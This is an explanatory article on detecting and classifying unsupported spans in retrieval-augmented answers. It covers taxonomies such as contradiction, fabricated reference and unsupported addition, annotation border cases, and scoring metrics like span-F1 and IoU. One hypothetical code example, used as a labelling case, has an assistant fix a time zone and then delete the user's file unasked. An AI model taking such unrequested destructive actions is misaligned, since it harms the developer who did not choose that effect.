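# Locating and classifying unsupported passages in retrieval-augmented answers

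## What a span-level detector with types reports

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model answers a question from documents fetched for that question. The system searches a collection, such as a company's help pages, and places the passages that look most relevant in the model's prompt next to the question. The usual reason for doing this, given in Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* (the documentation of a commercial checking service), is that a model's knowledge stops at the public data available when it was trained, so anything private or more recent has to come in through the prompt. The fetched material is called the *context*. For a coding assistant, it can also be source code or the output of a software tool.

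A model can depart from the context it is given. It writes by predicting likely continuations, and *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) points out that associations learned in training can conflict with the passage in the prompt. The search step can also fail. *SoK* (2026), a survey of RAG systems that search in several rounds, describes passages on the right topic that lack the needed fact, documents that disagree with each other, and long prompts whose middle the model overlooks. It also cites legal research tools that hallucinated at rates of up to 33% despite retrieval. Better search would only partly solve the problem. When the context held enough information to answer the question, most models tested in *Sufficient Context* (2024) still gave wrong answers more often than they declined to answer.

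How often a model invents an answer depends on the model and on how much text it has to handle. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) generated documents from a database of known facts and asked 35 openly downloadable models about things the documents did not contain, so any specific reply was an invention. With 32,000 tokens of documents in the prompt (a token is a word piece), the best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time, and other strong models did so 5–7% of the time. At 200,000 tokens, all eleven models that could take that much text invented answers more than 10% of the time. These rates do not carry over to ordinary traffic, because the questions were deliberately chosen to have no answer in the documents.

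*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used more natural requests about a supplied document, with an instruction to answer from that document alone. The best of fifteen models passed on 74.2% of them. That figure could overstate or understate how often the answers were grounded. An answer failed if a single claim lacked support, but also if it dodged the request, and the two language models that judged the answers matched human raters on only 76% and 72% of a held-out set. About four in five answers in that set were grounded, so a judge that approved everything would have matched the raters slightly more often. Newer models have appeared since, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a document in the prompt guarantees a grounded answer, and it hints that checking answers is itself difficult.

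### Support by the context and truth in the world

Suppose a shop's assistant has fetched one line of the returns policy:

> Returns are accepted within 30 days with a receipt (Section 4).

A customer asks how returns work, and the assistant replies:

> You can return items within 60 days with a receipt, as Section 9 states, and shipping is free.

The answer contains three faults. The number "60" is a *contradiction*, because the context gives 30. "Section 9" is a *fabricated reference*, because the context has no such section. "Shipping is free" is an *unsupported addition*, because the context contains nothing about shipping. The context does support the claim about the receipt.

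Now, the shop may in fact ship for free. In work on RAG that makes no difference: a *hallucination* is any part of the answer that the context does not support, even if it happens to be true. Elsewhere the word often means a false statement, and the two standards come apart in a precise way. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write them down for an answer $a$ made up of claims $c$ and a reference text $R$. Let $R \models c$ mean that the reference gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ that it contradicts the claim. Then:

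- under *faithfulness*, the answer is a hallucination if it contains some claim $c$ for which $R \models c$ does not hold;
- under *factual correctness*, it is a hallucination only if, for some claim $c$, either $R \models \neg c$ holds or $c$ is a specific factual claim and is false.

Under both standards, a bare correct answer passes, and an answer fails if it contradicts the reference or adds a false detail to a correct answer. The standards differ on a correct answer with a *true* detail that the reference lacks, which is where free shipping would fall. This difference is large enough to distort measurements. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then had language models label the same answers. For most pairings of judge and answering model, agreement with the human labels improved when the prompt asked about correctness instead of faithfulness.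 They studied general question answering, and note that faithfulness is often the intended target for RAG.

An operator may want to flag even true statements when the retrieved documents don't support them. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription plan includes priority email support. Such details differ between plans and change over time, so the operator relies on the product documentation rather than on whatever the model may have memorised elsewhere. Anyone can also check whether a statement is supported by reading the retrieved documents, without further research. *K-FinHallu* (2026), a Korean benchmark for financial question answering, likewise counts general knowledge as a fault when the retrieved passages don't support it. Its examples of such faults include failures from a deployed financial service.

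The drawback is that support does not guarantee truth. If the shop extended its returns window to 60 days last week and nobody updated the policy page, a detector will flag the correct 60 in an answer and pass an answer that repeats the outdated 30. Microsoft tells its customers to keep their sources accurate and current, and a detector of this kind has no other protection against a bad source.

Usage in the field is inconsistent. *HalluLens* (2025) argues for separating hallucination from factuality, but it counts a model's training data among the sources an answer may be consistent with, which is broader than the RAG sense. Microsoft defines ungrounded content as "non-factual or inaccurate from what was present in the source materials", which mixes factuality with consistency with the source. Its worked examples are clearer. In one, an answer gives an interest rate of 5% where the source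 has 4.5%, and the service flags the 5% only because the two figures differ.

### The inputs and the list of spans

*Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) defines the task in a way that fits all the material below. A detector takes a request, a context and a finished answer, and returns the *spans* (continuous stretches of characters) of the answer that the request and context do not support. Each span may also carry a category. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same definition but leaves out the request and judges the answer against the context only.

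The user's request matters for code, though it hardly matters for the returns policy. A newly written function won't be found in the repository, so the user's request justifies it. If the function also does something nobody requested, that extra behaviour is a fault, even though the code is valid and every name in it is real.

Kovács and colleagues give the detector only what an outside checker would have after the answer is written, so it gets no probabilities from the model that wrote it. Other detectors use a language model's internal representations. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) compares these representations with and without the retrieved documents, on the theory that the documents should change them more for supported words than for unsupported ones.

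Span-level detection is useful because faults tend to take up only a small part of a long RAG answer and the rest is sound, as Furumai and colleagues observe. In the returns answer, the faults take up 27 of 94 characters. The proportion can be far smaller in code, as in Kovács and colleagues' example of a single invented method name inside an otherwise correct call.

Positions need a convention. Counting from 0, and writing the end as the position just after the last character, "60" occupies 28–30, "Section 9" 55–64 and "shipping is free" 77–93. Su and colleagues instead include the last character in the range, which would make the first span 28–29. Among deployed services, Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* reports positions in bytes. A euro sign takes three bytes in UTF-8, so one early in the answer puts every later byte position two ahead of the character position, and an interface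 that treats bytes as characters would highlight the wrong text. The response format in Microsoft's *Text Groundedness Detection Operations* avoids this problem by giving each offset in three units.

### Three levels of output

A detector can report on the returns answer at three levels of detail.

| Level | Report on the returns answer |
|---|---|
| Verdict on the answer | Unsupported |
| Untyped spans | "60" (28–30); "Section 9" (55–64); "shipping is free" (77–93) |
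| Typed spans | "60" (28–30): contradiction; "Section 9" (55–64): fabricated reference; "shipping is free" (77–93): unsupported addition |

The single verdict would be the same if the answer had only one of the three faults. Some services return a score instead. Google Cloud's runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the share of claims that the sources support. It treats each sentence as one claim, so one wrong detail makes the whole sentence ungrounded. In Google's example, "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" counts as ungrounded even though the detail about Winslet is right. The returns answer is one sentence, so all of it would count as ungrounded, including the part about the receipt.

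Many detectors return spans without types. *SOPO* (2026), a method for training span detectors, uses a prompt that requests reasoning steps followed by a plain list of the hallucinated passages. Microsoft's response format has a true-or-false field for the whole text and a list of the ungrounded passages. A span can still include more text than necessary. In KR Labs' documentation for LettuceDetect, its open-source family of detectors, one answer gives the population of France as 69 million. The sample output flags the entire sentence, with a confidence of 0.99, when flagging the figure alone would have been enough.

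LettuceDetect's *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*, a newer model in the same family, returns each unsupported passage with a category and a finer subcategory. In an example from its documentation, the context names Paris as the capital of France but gives no population figures, and the answer adds, "Its population is 2 million." The detector flags this as an unsupported addition, even though the figure is about right for the city. The page has two code samples for this example. One output marks the full sentence and gives it the subcategory "numerical", while the other marks only "2 million" and calls it a "claim". Both assign the same main category, so this one toy example shows that span boundaries and subcategories can vary even when the main category does not.

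People use *binary* for either of the first two levels. Su and colleagues call detection binary when it yields one yes-or-no decision per answer, and so does KR Labs' *Evaluation*, a guide to scoring LettuceDetect models. But KR Labs' *lettucedect v2 taxonomy head*, the page for a model that assigns types, uses "binary detector" for a model that finds spans without assigning them types. A *binary flag* can therefore be a supported/unsupported verdict on a whole answer or on a single span.

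Any claim that types are worth having should rest on a comparison between typed and untyped spans, because only that comparison isolates what the types add. Typed spans look far more informative than a verdict on the whole answer, but much of that gain comes from knowing where the fault is.

### Tokens, encoders and generative models

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are short whole words or fragments of longer ones, so a detector that works on tokens has to convert its results back into character positions. A model's *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training, determine what it does with the tokens. Kovács and colleagues built detectors ranging from about 300 million to 8 billion parameters and compared them with a general model of 550 billion.

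An *encoder* processes the whole text at once and computes, for every token, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its surroundings on both sides. Adding a small layer that turns each list into a decision produces a *token classifier*, which labels every token of the answer as supported or unsupported. Consecutive unsupported tokens form a span. Kovács and colleagues trained a token classifier with 307 million parameters that handles up to 8,192 tokens of request, context and answer combined. In its basic form, it does not assign types to the spans.

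A *generative model*, such as a chatbot, writes text one token at a time, choosing each token based on everything before it. Used as a detector, the model receives the request, the context and the answer, and writes out the passages at fault. A program then searches for those passages in the answer to recover their positions, which works only if the model has copied them exactly. The model can easily report types too, by writing one more word for the category. The generative detector that Kovács and colleagues favour has 2 billion parameters and can handle up to 32,768 tokens.

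Both kinds of model start from general training on large amounts of text. *Fine-tuning* continues that training on a smaller set of examples for one job. Here the examples are answers whose unsupported spans are already marked, and training adjusts the model's parameters until its output comes close to the marks. Kovács and colleagues used 145,250 such examples. An *LLM judge* is a general model used without fine-tuning, with the job described in its prompt. The researchers used the same basic prompt, which defined a hallucinated span and listed the categories, to fine-tune the generative detector and to instruct the judges.

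## Defining the categories

The categories in that prompt come from research on automatic summarization. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan et al., 2020), trained annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and marked every span that the article did not support. They then classified the spans by where the material came from. An *intrinsic* hallucination misuses material from the article, while an *extrinsic* one adds material the article does not contain. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won a primary to run for mayor of London, and that his main rival was likely to be Sadiq Khan. One summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic hallucination because both the man and the office appear in the article. Another called Goldsmith "Nigel", which is extrinsic because that name does not appear in the article.

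Researchers now often use the same two words for a slightly different distinction. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, call an error intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the context and extrinsic if the context cannot verify it. The two definitions usually give an error the same label, but they differ on the Khan error. The article neither confirms nor denies that he had been mayor, so the error is intrinsic by the 2020 definition and extrinsic by the 2026 one. Anyone comparing counts of "intrinsic" errors across papers should check which definition each paper uses.

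### Five sets of definitions

For RAG, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, kept the distinction between conflict and absence and divided each side by how obvious the fault is. Their dataset holds nearly 18,000 model answers with hand-marked spans, and each span has one of four types:

- *Evident conflict* directly contradicts the context and is easy to verify, like a wrong number or a misspelled name. A restaurant's record had reservations set to "false", and the answer said that the restaurant takes them.
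- *Subtle conflict* changes the meaning of the context through a shift in wording. A reviewer complained that a restaurant was always crowded, and the answer placed the restaurant "in a crowded area".
- *Evident baseless information* is invented detail with no support. The record listed takeout, and the answer offered takeout and delivery.
- *Subtle baseless information* extends the context with inferred details, insights or sentiments. A reviewer praised the "amazing happy hour", and the answer said that it runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm.

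Evident and subtle baseless information are hard to tell apart, as the examples show. Invented opening hours look at least as blatant as an invented delivery service.

*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) defines six types of hallucination for a detector called FAVA. Three of them cover statements that the evidence contradicts. An *entity* error is a single wrong name, date or similar item, and replacing it makes the sentence true. A *relation* error is a wrong verb, preposition or adjective, as in "Messi acquired PSG" for "Messi was acquired by PSG". In a *sentence* error, the whole statement is false and no small edit would correct it. The other three types cover statements that nobody can confirm. An *invented* error involves something that does not exist, a *subjective* error is an opinion about something that exists,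 and an *unverifiable* error is a factual statement that a search can neither support nor refute, such as one about what Messi sings to his family.

These six types are for answers written without supplied documents, so the evidence is whatever a web search returns. This can change a sentence's category. Suppose the shop from the earlier example charges for shipping and says so on a page that the system did not fetch. Mishra and colleagues would then classify "Shipping is free" as a contradiction, while a RAG detector given only the returns policy would classify it as an unsupported addition.

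Kovács and colleagues drew on both schemes for the three categories used here. Their prompt defines a contradiction as a conflict with the context, such as a wrong value, number, date, name or relationship. A fabricated reference is an entity, name, identifier or section absent from the context, and an unsupported addition is a claim, detail or behaviour that the context never states. Each span also gets one of 13 subcategories, most of which describe the part of the answer at fault: entity, temporal, numerical, relational, identifier, value, section, attribute, claim, behaviour, subjective, elaboration and unspecified. In the returns answer, "60" would be a numerical contradiction and "Section 9" a fabricated reference to a section. The first two categories overlap on names, because many wrong names are also absent from the context and so fit both definitions.

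Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wanted one detector for summaries, dialogue, poems, maths problems and more. Their scheme, in *HAD*, is the widest of the five, with 11 categories in five groups.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Instruction inconsistency | *Task type inconsistency*: the output performs a different task. *Task requirement inconsistency*: it misses a required format, length, subject or tone. |
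| Input context inconsistency | *Contradiction with input content*. *Baseless information*: unsupported content in a task that demands strict adherence to the input. *Information omission*: a needed detail is missing. |
| Internal inconsistency | *Contradiction within output content*. *Structural incoherence*: repeated or disjointed text. |
| Fact contradiction | *Factual recall error*: one wrong atomic fact. *Factual inference error*: several facts confused or wrongly connected. |
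| Fact fabrication | *Fabricated entity*: a thing that does not exist. *Fictional attribution*: an unconfirmable claim or quote about a real thing. |

Much of this lies outside the question of whether a context supports a span. An omission has no position in the answer. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the input says that Sophie was exhausted after a long day at school, and the output is "Tom found Sophie exhausted." The marked span is "after a long day at school", which is missing from the output, so a detector that returns character positions in the answer cannot report it.

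Chen and colleagues apply four labels to whole sentences instead of spans. *Supported* and *Contradicted* have their ordinary meanings, and *Not Mentioned* means that the article neither confirms nor refutes the sentence. *Supplementary* marks text that does not pertain to the question, such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article." These sentences count as faithful even though no document supports them. Without this label, an annotator who applied the definition of a hallucination literally would have to flag even polite opening remarks.

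### How the labels correspond

The table below sorts the labels under the three categories of Kovács and colleagues.

| Scheme | Contradiction | Fabricated reference | Unsupported addition | Outside the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Extrinsic; intrinsic if it recombines the source's own terms | None |
| Niu and colleagues | Evident conflict; subtle conflict | No separate label: baseless information or evident conflict | Evident or subtle baseless information | None |
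| Mishra and colleagues | Entity; relation; sentence | Invented if the thing does not exist; entity if it exists but is the wrong one | Unverifiable; subjective; a contradictory type if the web refutes it | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Contradiction with input content | Fabricated entity; baseless information | Baseless information; fictional attribution; factual recall or inference error | Both instruction types; omission; contradiction within output; structural incoherence |
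| Chen and colleagues | Contradicted | Not Mentioned or Contradicted | Not Mentioned | Supported; Supplementary |

The contradiction column is fairly stable, apart from the shift in the meaning of "intrinsic". In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) compared more benchmarks and also found recurring groups of conflicts and unsupported additions. They describe the correspondences as many-to-many because a label's meaning depends on the task, the evidence and the annotation rules.

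Errors in names are the hardest to classify. Niu and colleagues list misspelled names under evident conflict. Xu and colleagues similarly treat an answer that writes "Imposters Syndrome" where the request had "Imposter Syndrome" as an example of contradicting the input. But when a summary turned Zac Goldsmith into "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", Maynez and colleagues called the error extrinsic because no such MP exists. All three decisions are defensible, but they put very similar errors on opposite sides of the main divide.

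A lookup table cannot convert one dataset's labels into another's without loss. A RAGTruth span marked as baseless could be a fabricated reference or an unsupported addition, and someone has to read it to tell which. Merging categories is easier, since a team that needs only conflict and absence can reduce RAGTruth's four types to two, as Niu and colleagues did when they wrote prompts for detectors.

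### What the schemes divide by

Most of the mismatches arise because the schemes mix several ways of dividing errors. One is by *relation to the evidence*, meaning whether the evidence contradicts the span or doesn't address it. Another is by *surface element*, such as a number, a date, a verb or a method name. FRANK, a summarization benchmark that Belikova and Rykov describe, makes many distinctions of this second kind, with separate labels for wrong predicates, entities, circumstances, pronoun references and links between sentences.

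Faults can also be classified by *severity*, which researchers measure in different ways. Niu and colleagues measure it largely by how easily a reader could verify the fault. The benchmark FaithBench classifies hallucinations by how acceptable they are, as questionable, benign or unwanted. The two measures can give very different results. For example, a wrong dosage in a medical answer may be very hard to spot and also the worst error in it.

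Some schemes also classify passages by whether their content can be checked. Belikova and Rykov report that the ANAH benchmark has a "No Fact" label for sentences with nothing to check. Mishra and colleagues' unverifiable and subjective types rest on the same idea. *PFME* (2024) criticises those two types, along with the invented type, as subjective and lacking standard criteria. It rebuilds the six types around whether factual evidence can settle the statement and whether a small edit can correct it.

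A single span has a value on each of these scales. "60" in the returns answer conflicts with the context, is a number, is easy to spot and is easy to check. A list of labels that draws on several scales causes problems because a span can fit two labels at once. For example, an enthusiastic opinion about a product that does not exist is both subjective and invented. The label "fabricated reference" also causes this problem because it combines a relation to the evidence (absence) with a surface element (a name), while "contradiction" refers only to a relation.

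### Few categories or many

Belikova and Rykov point out that a binary flag does not distinguish between a contradiction, an unsupported addition, a swapped entity and an invalid inference. Extra categories are worth having where those faults need different treatment. Mishra and colleagues argue for them because entity and relation errors often need only a replaced phrase, whereas the other types call for deletion. They add that the effort of checking differs, since one good source can show that an entity is wrong, but concluding that something does not exist requires searching several.

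Detailed categories can also help a developer see what a model gets wrong. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), an Arabic dataset, has five broad types and 22 narrow ones. It assigns them to spans because one answer can combine, say, a wrong entity with a fabricated source. Factual contradictions made up 58.9% of the marked spans overall but 92.6% in science, which is useful for deciding what to fix. The five broad types are enough to show that difference, so it supports classifying errors by type but gives little reason to use 22 types.

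The main problem with a long list of categories is overlap. Kovács and colleagues found subcategories harder to predict than categories, especially in ordinary prose, where "claim", "elaboration", "value" and "relational" can all describe the same span. Similarly, Mishra and colleagues' human annotators agreed less often on the exact type of error than on whether a sentence was wrong.

Rare categories are a separate problem because a handful of examples is too few to train or test a detector. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) counts the hallucinated characters of each RAGTruth type in its data. Subtle conflict accounts for 339 of about 18,000 in the summaries and none in question answering. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, two of the five broad types, logical inconsistency and nonsensical or irrelevant responses, together make up 2.6% of the spans.

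In the same RAGTruth data, even a two-way split between baseless spans and conflicts reveals a large difference in detection. In question answering, the detector in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* found 87.6% of the characters in evident baseless spans but only 14.0% of those in evident conflicts. Because baseless spans are far more numerous there, an overall figure would mostly reflect them and would hide the detector's failure to find most wrong numbers and names. Dividing the spans further into evident and subtle adds less. In question answering, the detector found 91.2% of the characters in subtle baseless spans, slightly more than in evident ones. In summaries the order was reversed, with 37.7% for subtle and 50.1% for evident. Niu and colleagues also found evident faults easier to detect with their own detectors, so severity carries some information,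 but the gap between baseless spans and conflicts is much wider in these results.

A small set of main categories seems the better default. The three used here separate faults that need different checks: comparing a value with the context, searching for a name, and looking for any support at all. A team that wants more detail can add subcategories, as Kovács and colleagues do, and ignore them if they prove unreliable. The team can merge detailed labels later, but splitting coarse ones would mean annotating the data again. This is a fair reason to collect subcategories when annotators' time is cheap, but a weaker reason to show them to users.

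### Border cases

**A wrong section number.** The returns policy cites Section 4 and the answer cites Section 9. This is probably a fabricated reference, although the wrong number makes it look like a contradiction. The number is part of a name, and nothing in the context has that name. The code examples built by Kovács and colleagues suggest this classification. To create a fabricated reference, they had a model replace a real method, attribute or keyword with a plausible one that did not exist, and they discarded the example if the new name already occurred in the evidence. The new name conflicted with a correct one, but they still labeled it a fabricated reference because it was absent from the evidence.

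If the policy did have a Section 9, but it was about gift cards, the citation would be a contradiction because the section would exist but not contain the rule. The category depends on whether the cited name appears in the evidence.

The absence test gives awkward results for people's names. One example in the prompt of Mishra and colleagues credits the novel *Marooned on Mars* to Andy Weir, where the reference names Lester del Rey. They mark this as an entity error. Under the absence test it is a fabricated reference, although Weir is a real novelist. The alternative is to reserve "fabricated reference" for things a reader would look up, such as sections, sources, links and method names, and to treat a wrong person or place as a contradiction. This is closer to ordinary usage, but it requires deciding what kind of thing each name stands for, whereas a program can largely check for absence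 by searching. Either rule works if all labellers follow the same one.

"Fabricated" can also be too strong a label. An answer may cite the ninth section of a policy when the system fetched only a different page of that policy. The label then means only that the fetched evidence does not mention the section. Chen and colleagues tell annotators to ignore wrong reference numbers in square brackets, because the software removes them before a user sees the answer. In a product that displays its citations, that rule would hide the errors that users are likely to follow up.

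**A true fact that the context lacks.** An answer names a local official or says that a restaurant takes credit cards. This may well be true, but it isn't in the documents. Niu and colleagues follow the usual RAG standard and mark such spans as hallucinations, but they add a second label, *implicit_true*, for applications with other needs.

The extra label applies to 1,928 of the dataset's 14,289 spans, or 13.5%. Adding up the counts for each model, it applies to about 29% of the spans in question answering, 10% in descriptions of businesses written from structured data, and 8% in summaries. A stricter or looser policy on true additions would therefore matter most in question answering, the closest of the three tasks to what a typical RAG assistant does.

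Maynez and colleagues took the more permissive view that a summary may add background knowledge if the result is factual, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their own data were erroneous. The summarization systems they tested date from 2020 or earlier, and newer models encode more factual knowledge. A span's relation to the context does not depend on whether the span is true, so truth works better as a separate field than as a category. An operator who tolerates true additions can then filter them out without relabelling anything.

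Business records in RAGTruth contain fields such as outdoor seating, whose value can be true, false or *null*, which means that no value is recorded. Models often reported null as a negative, for example by saying that a restaurant has no outdoor seating. Niu and colleagues treat null as unknown, since the records normally express a negative as "False" or "No". They class these spans as evident baseless information and add the label *due_to_null*. Under the three categories used here, the spans are unsupported additions, because an unknown value cannot conflict with anything.

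There are 1,642 such spans, 11.5% of the dataset, and the choice affects how models compare. In the business descriptions, GPT-4 had 354 marked spans and GPT-3.5 had 384, so they look about equally prone to error. But 209 of GPT-4's spans came from null values, against 69 of GPT-3.5's. Without those spans, GPT-4 has 145 and GPT-3.5 has 315. The second comparison would be the right one for a database where an empty field means "no". The convention for null should therefore be in the context or the detector's prompt, so that it is available to both annotators and models.

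A **reasonable inference** from the source counts as supported, so that a detector does not flag every paraphrase. Maynez and colleagues do not count anything that can be inferred from the document as unsupported, and Chen and colleagues tell annotators to accept calculations, paraphrases and conclusions reached by reasoning from the article. In one of their examples, a company will "pick, pack, ship, and provide customer service" for products, and the answer that it handles fulfilment logistics is labelled Supported.

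Yet Niu and colleagues list "inferred details" under subtle baseless information. In their example, a recipe's instruction to stir in onions becomes an instruction to stir in *cooked* onions in the answer. The two positions are consistent if an "inference" must be true given the context, not merely likely. Picking, packing and shipping products is fulfilment, whereas the onions in mashed potato are only probably cooked, because the recipe doesn't rule out raw ones.

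The same mistake is easy to make when a passage stops short. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a water polo report breaks off after "scoring on 3", and the answer says that the team scored on 3 of 5 attempts. The label is Not Mentioned, however plausible the completion. Chen and colleagues let annotators look up general terms and concepts that the article doesn't explain, but not specific events, dates or people. For example, an article about a new film quotes Pete Docter without giving his job. An answer that calls him Pixar's chief creative officer is labeled Not Mentioned, even though a quick search would confirm it.

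How likely something must be before it "follows" is a matter of judgement that no definition will settle. A medical service may want to require a higher likelihood than a restaurant guide would. A few dozen worked examples from the service's own traffic would probably help annotators more than a longer definition.

**Code that does something nobody asked for.** Kovács and colleagues judge contradictions and unsupported additions in code mostly against the request, because new code is meant to fulfil it. They use the repository and its libraries to identify fabricated references. Suppose a developer asks an assistant to correct the time zone in a function that reads dates from a file. If the new version corrects the time zone but then deletes the file, the deletion is an unsupported addition. If it converts the dates to the wrong time zone, it contradicts the request. If it calls a conversion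 method that no library provides, the call is a fabricated reference.

Helpful but unrequested additions are hard to classify. For example, a developer who asks for a file reader might welcome a check that the file exists. Annotators must decide what can reasonably be inferred from the request, as they do with a document. A check that any competent version would need can count as supported, but a new log file or a changed default has an effect that the developer did not choose. Requests are often short and vague, so annotators will disagree about these additions more than they do about a wrong date.

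### Choosing one category for a span

None of the five schemes gives a complete order of questions for deciding among these three categories, but the rules above can be combined into such an order. The unit should be a span, the smallest stretch of the answer that somebody would have to replace or remove, and two separate faults make two spans. The evidence is the context, plus the request when the answer is code. Separate fields record whether the span is true in the world, whether it comes from a null value, and how serious it is, so the questions don't cover these.

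1. **Does the span claim or do anything?** If not, leave it unflagged. This covers greetings and remarks such as "this answer is based on the documents provided".

2. **Does the evidence state it, or does it have to be true given the evidence?** If so, the span is supported. When two documents disagree, Chen and colleagues have annotators consider the source, its date and its authority before they choose a label.

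3. **Is the span a name for a source, section, entity or identifier that occurs nowhere in the evidence?** If so, it is a *fabricated reference*, like "Section 9" in the returns answer. Names that the answer's own code defines count as present. In prose, a recognisable misspelling counts as the name it stands for and goes on to the next question, but in code a misspelled method name is a fabricated reference, because the call will fail. A longer claim that merely mentions an unknown name also goes on, since correcting the name would not repair it.

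4. **Is it impossible for both the span and the evidence to be right?** If so, it is a *contradiction*, like "60" against 30. For code this includes doing what the request asked for in the wrong way. Some conflicts depend on how much one reads into the evidence. Chen and colleagues discuss a page dated August 1 that gives "today's" share price, and an answer that reports the same price for August 8. They label it Contradicted, although the page has nothing on August 8. Their rule for ties is to prefer Contradicted when several labels seem equally good, and putting this question before the last one has the same effect.

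5. **Is anything left?** Then the span is an *unsupported addition*. Free shipping, the cooked onions, the null field reported as "no" and the deleted file all end up here.

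## Scoring a detector

A program scores a detector by comparing the spans it marks with *gold* spans, which people have marked in the same answers. In the returns answer, the gold spans are "60" (2 characters), "Section 9" (9) and "shipping is free" (16), or 27 characters in total. Suppose a detector marks "within 60 days" (14 characters) as a contradiction and "Section 9" as an unsupported addition, but misses "shipping is free". It finds two of the three faults, but the first span is too wide and the second has the wrong type. Depending on the measure, it scores anywhere from 0.08 to full marks.

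### Counting characters

Let $G$ be the set of character positions inside the gold spans and $P$ the set of positions that the detector flagged. *Precision* is the share of flagged characters that are really at fault, *recall* is the share of faulty characters that the detector flagged, and *span-F1* is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|G|},\qquad \text{span-F1}=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,|P\cap G|}{|P|+|G|}$$

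Su and colleagues use these formulas, as does *SOPO*. The example detector flagged 14 + 9 = 23 characters, of which 2 + 9 = 11 lie in gold spans. Precision is therefore 11/23 (0.48), recall is 11/27 (0.41), and span-F1 is 22/50 (0.44).

*Intersection over union* (IoU) divides the same overlap by all the characters that either side marked:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap G|}{|P\cup G|}$$

Here that is 11/39, or 0.28. IoU is usually lower than span-F1, but on a single answer it carries the same information, because span-F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$. Huang and Lane (2026), whose benchmark *SHAM-Bench* combines six datasets with marked spans, therefore expect the two measures to rank detectors similarly. Averages over several answers can still rank detectors differently. A detector with an IoU of 0.5 on each of two answers has a lower mean IoU than one that scores 1.0 and 0.1 (0.50 against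 0.55), but a higher mean span-F1 (0.67 against 0.59).

The next table scores some other ways of marking the returns answer.

| Passages marked | Precision | Recall | Span-F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "within 60 days" and "Section 9" | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| "60" and "Section 9" | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| "shipping is free" | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| "Section 9" and "shipping is free" | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
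| The whole answer | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

Marking "60" instead of "within 60 days" raises span-F1 from 0.44 to 0.58, although both point a reader to the same wrong number. Loose boundaries lower the score sharply when gold spans are short. The original detector, which marks the longer phrase, scores slightly worse than one that flags the entire answer. *SOPO* similarly warns that when a gold span is only a few words long, a one-token error can cut the score from 1.0 to 0.2.

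Loose boundaries are common. Huang and Lane prompted GPT-5-mini to list unsupported passages, and its spans overlapped 7,542 of 10,066 gold spans, or 74.9%. Spans that were too long exceeded the gold span by 23 words on average, and those that were too short fell short by 31. Extra words do damage if software will delete or replace the span, but matter very little if a person will read the highlighted passage. The gold boundaries also partly reflect annotators' habits, since *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found that human annotators often disagree about exactly where a hallucination starts and ends.

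Long spans cause the opposite problem. A detector that finds only "shipping is free" scores 0.74, while one that finds both of the other faults exactly scores 0.58. Missing only the "60" lowers the score by just 0.04, even though the wrong returns window would probably cause the shop the most trouble. A detector can therefore miss many wrong numbers with little effect on its score.

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* uses a measure that gives every span equal weight. Recall is the average share of each gold span that the detector covered, and precision is the average share of each predicted span that falls within a gold span. When both are computed over characters, the detector that finds "60" and "Section 9" now scores 0.80, the one that finds only "shipping is free" scores 0.50, and the one with the wide boundary scores 0.62. These scores seem closer to how a reader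 would judge the three results, but few papers report this measure.

Some detectors discard very short spans. *Sckwoky at SHROOM-Visions* (Kulakov, Solikhov and Bondarenko, 2026) describes a detector for answers about images that removes predicted spans of fewer than three characters, so it would delete "60". Changing the minimum length between one and three characters moved IoU by at most 0.008 in English, French and Italian, either because such short spans were rare or because they had too little effect on the score. In Chinese, where a single character can be a complete error, the three-character minimum lowered IoU by 0.015.

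### Adding the category

*Category-gated span-F1* counts an overlapping character only if the detector also gave it the right category. With $P_k$ and $G_k$ for the characters that the detector and the annotators assigned to category $k$, and one category per character, it is

$$\text{gated span-F1}=\frac{2\sum_k |P_k\cap G_k|}{|P|+|G|}$$

The example detector labeled "Section 9" an unsupported addition, but it is a fabricated reference, so those nine characters no longer count as correct. Only the two characters of "60" still count, and the score drops from 0.44 to 4/50, or 0.08. Tightening the boundary would raise the score only to 0.11.

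A gated score combines errors in finding faults with errors in naming them. Dividing it by the ordinary span-F1 gives the share of correctly located characters that also have the right category, because the denominators cancel. That share is 2/11, or 18%, in the example. It is about 85% for the 2-billion-parameter detector of Kovács and colleagues, which scores 0.689 ungated and 0.585 gated. They also report a version gated by subcategory, which works the same way.

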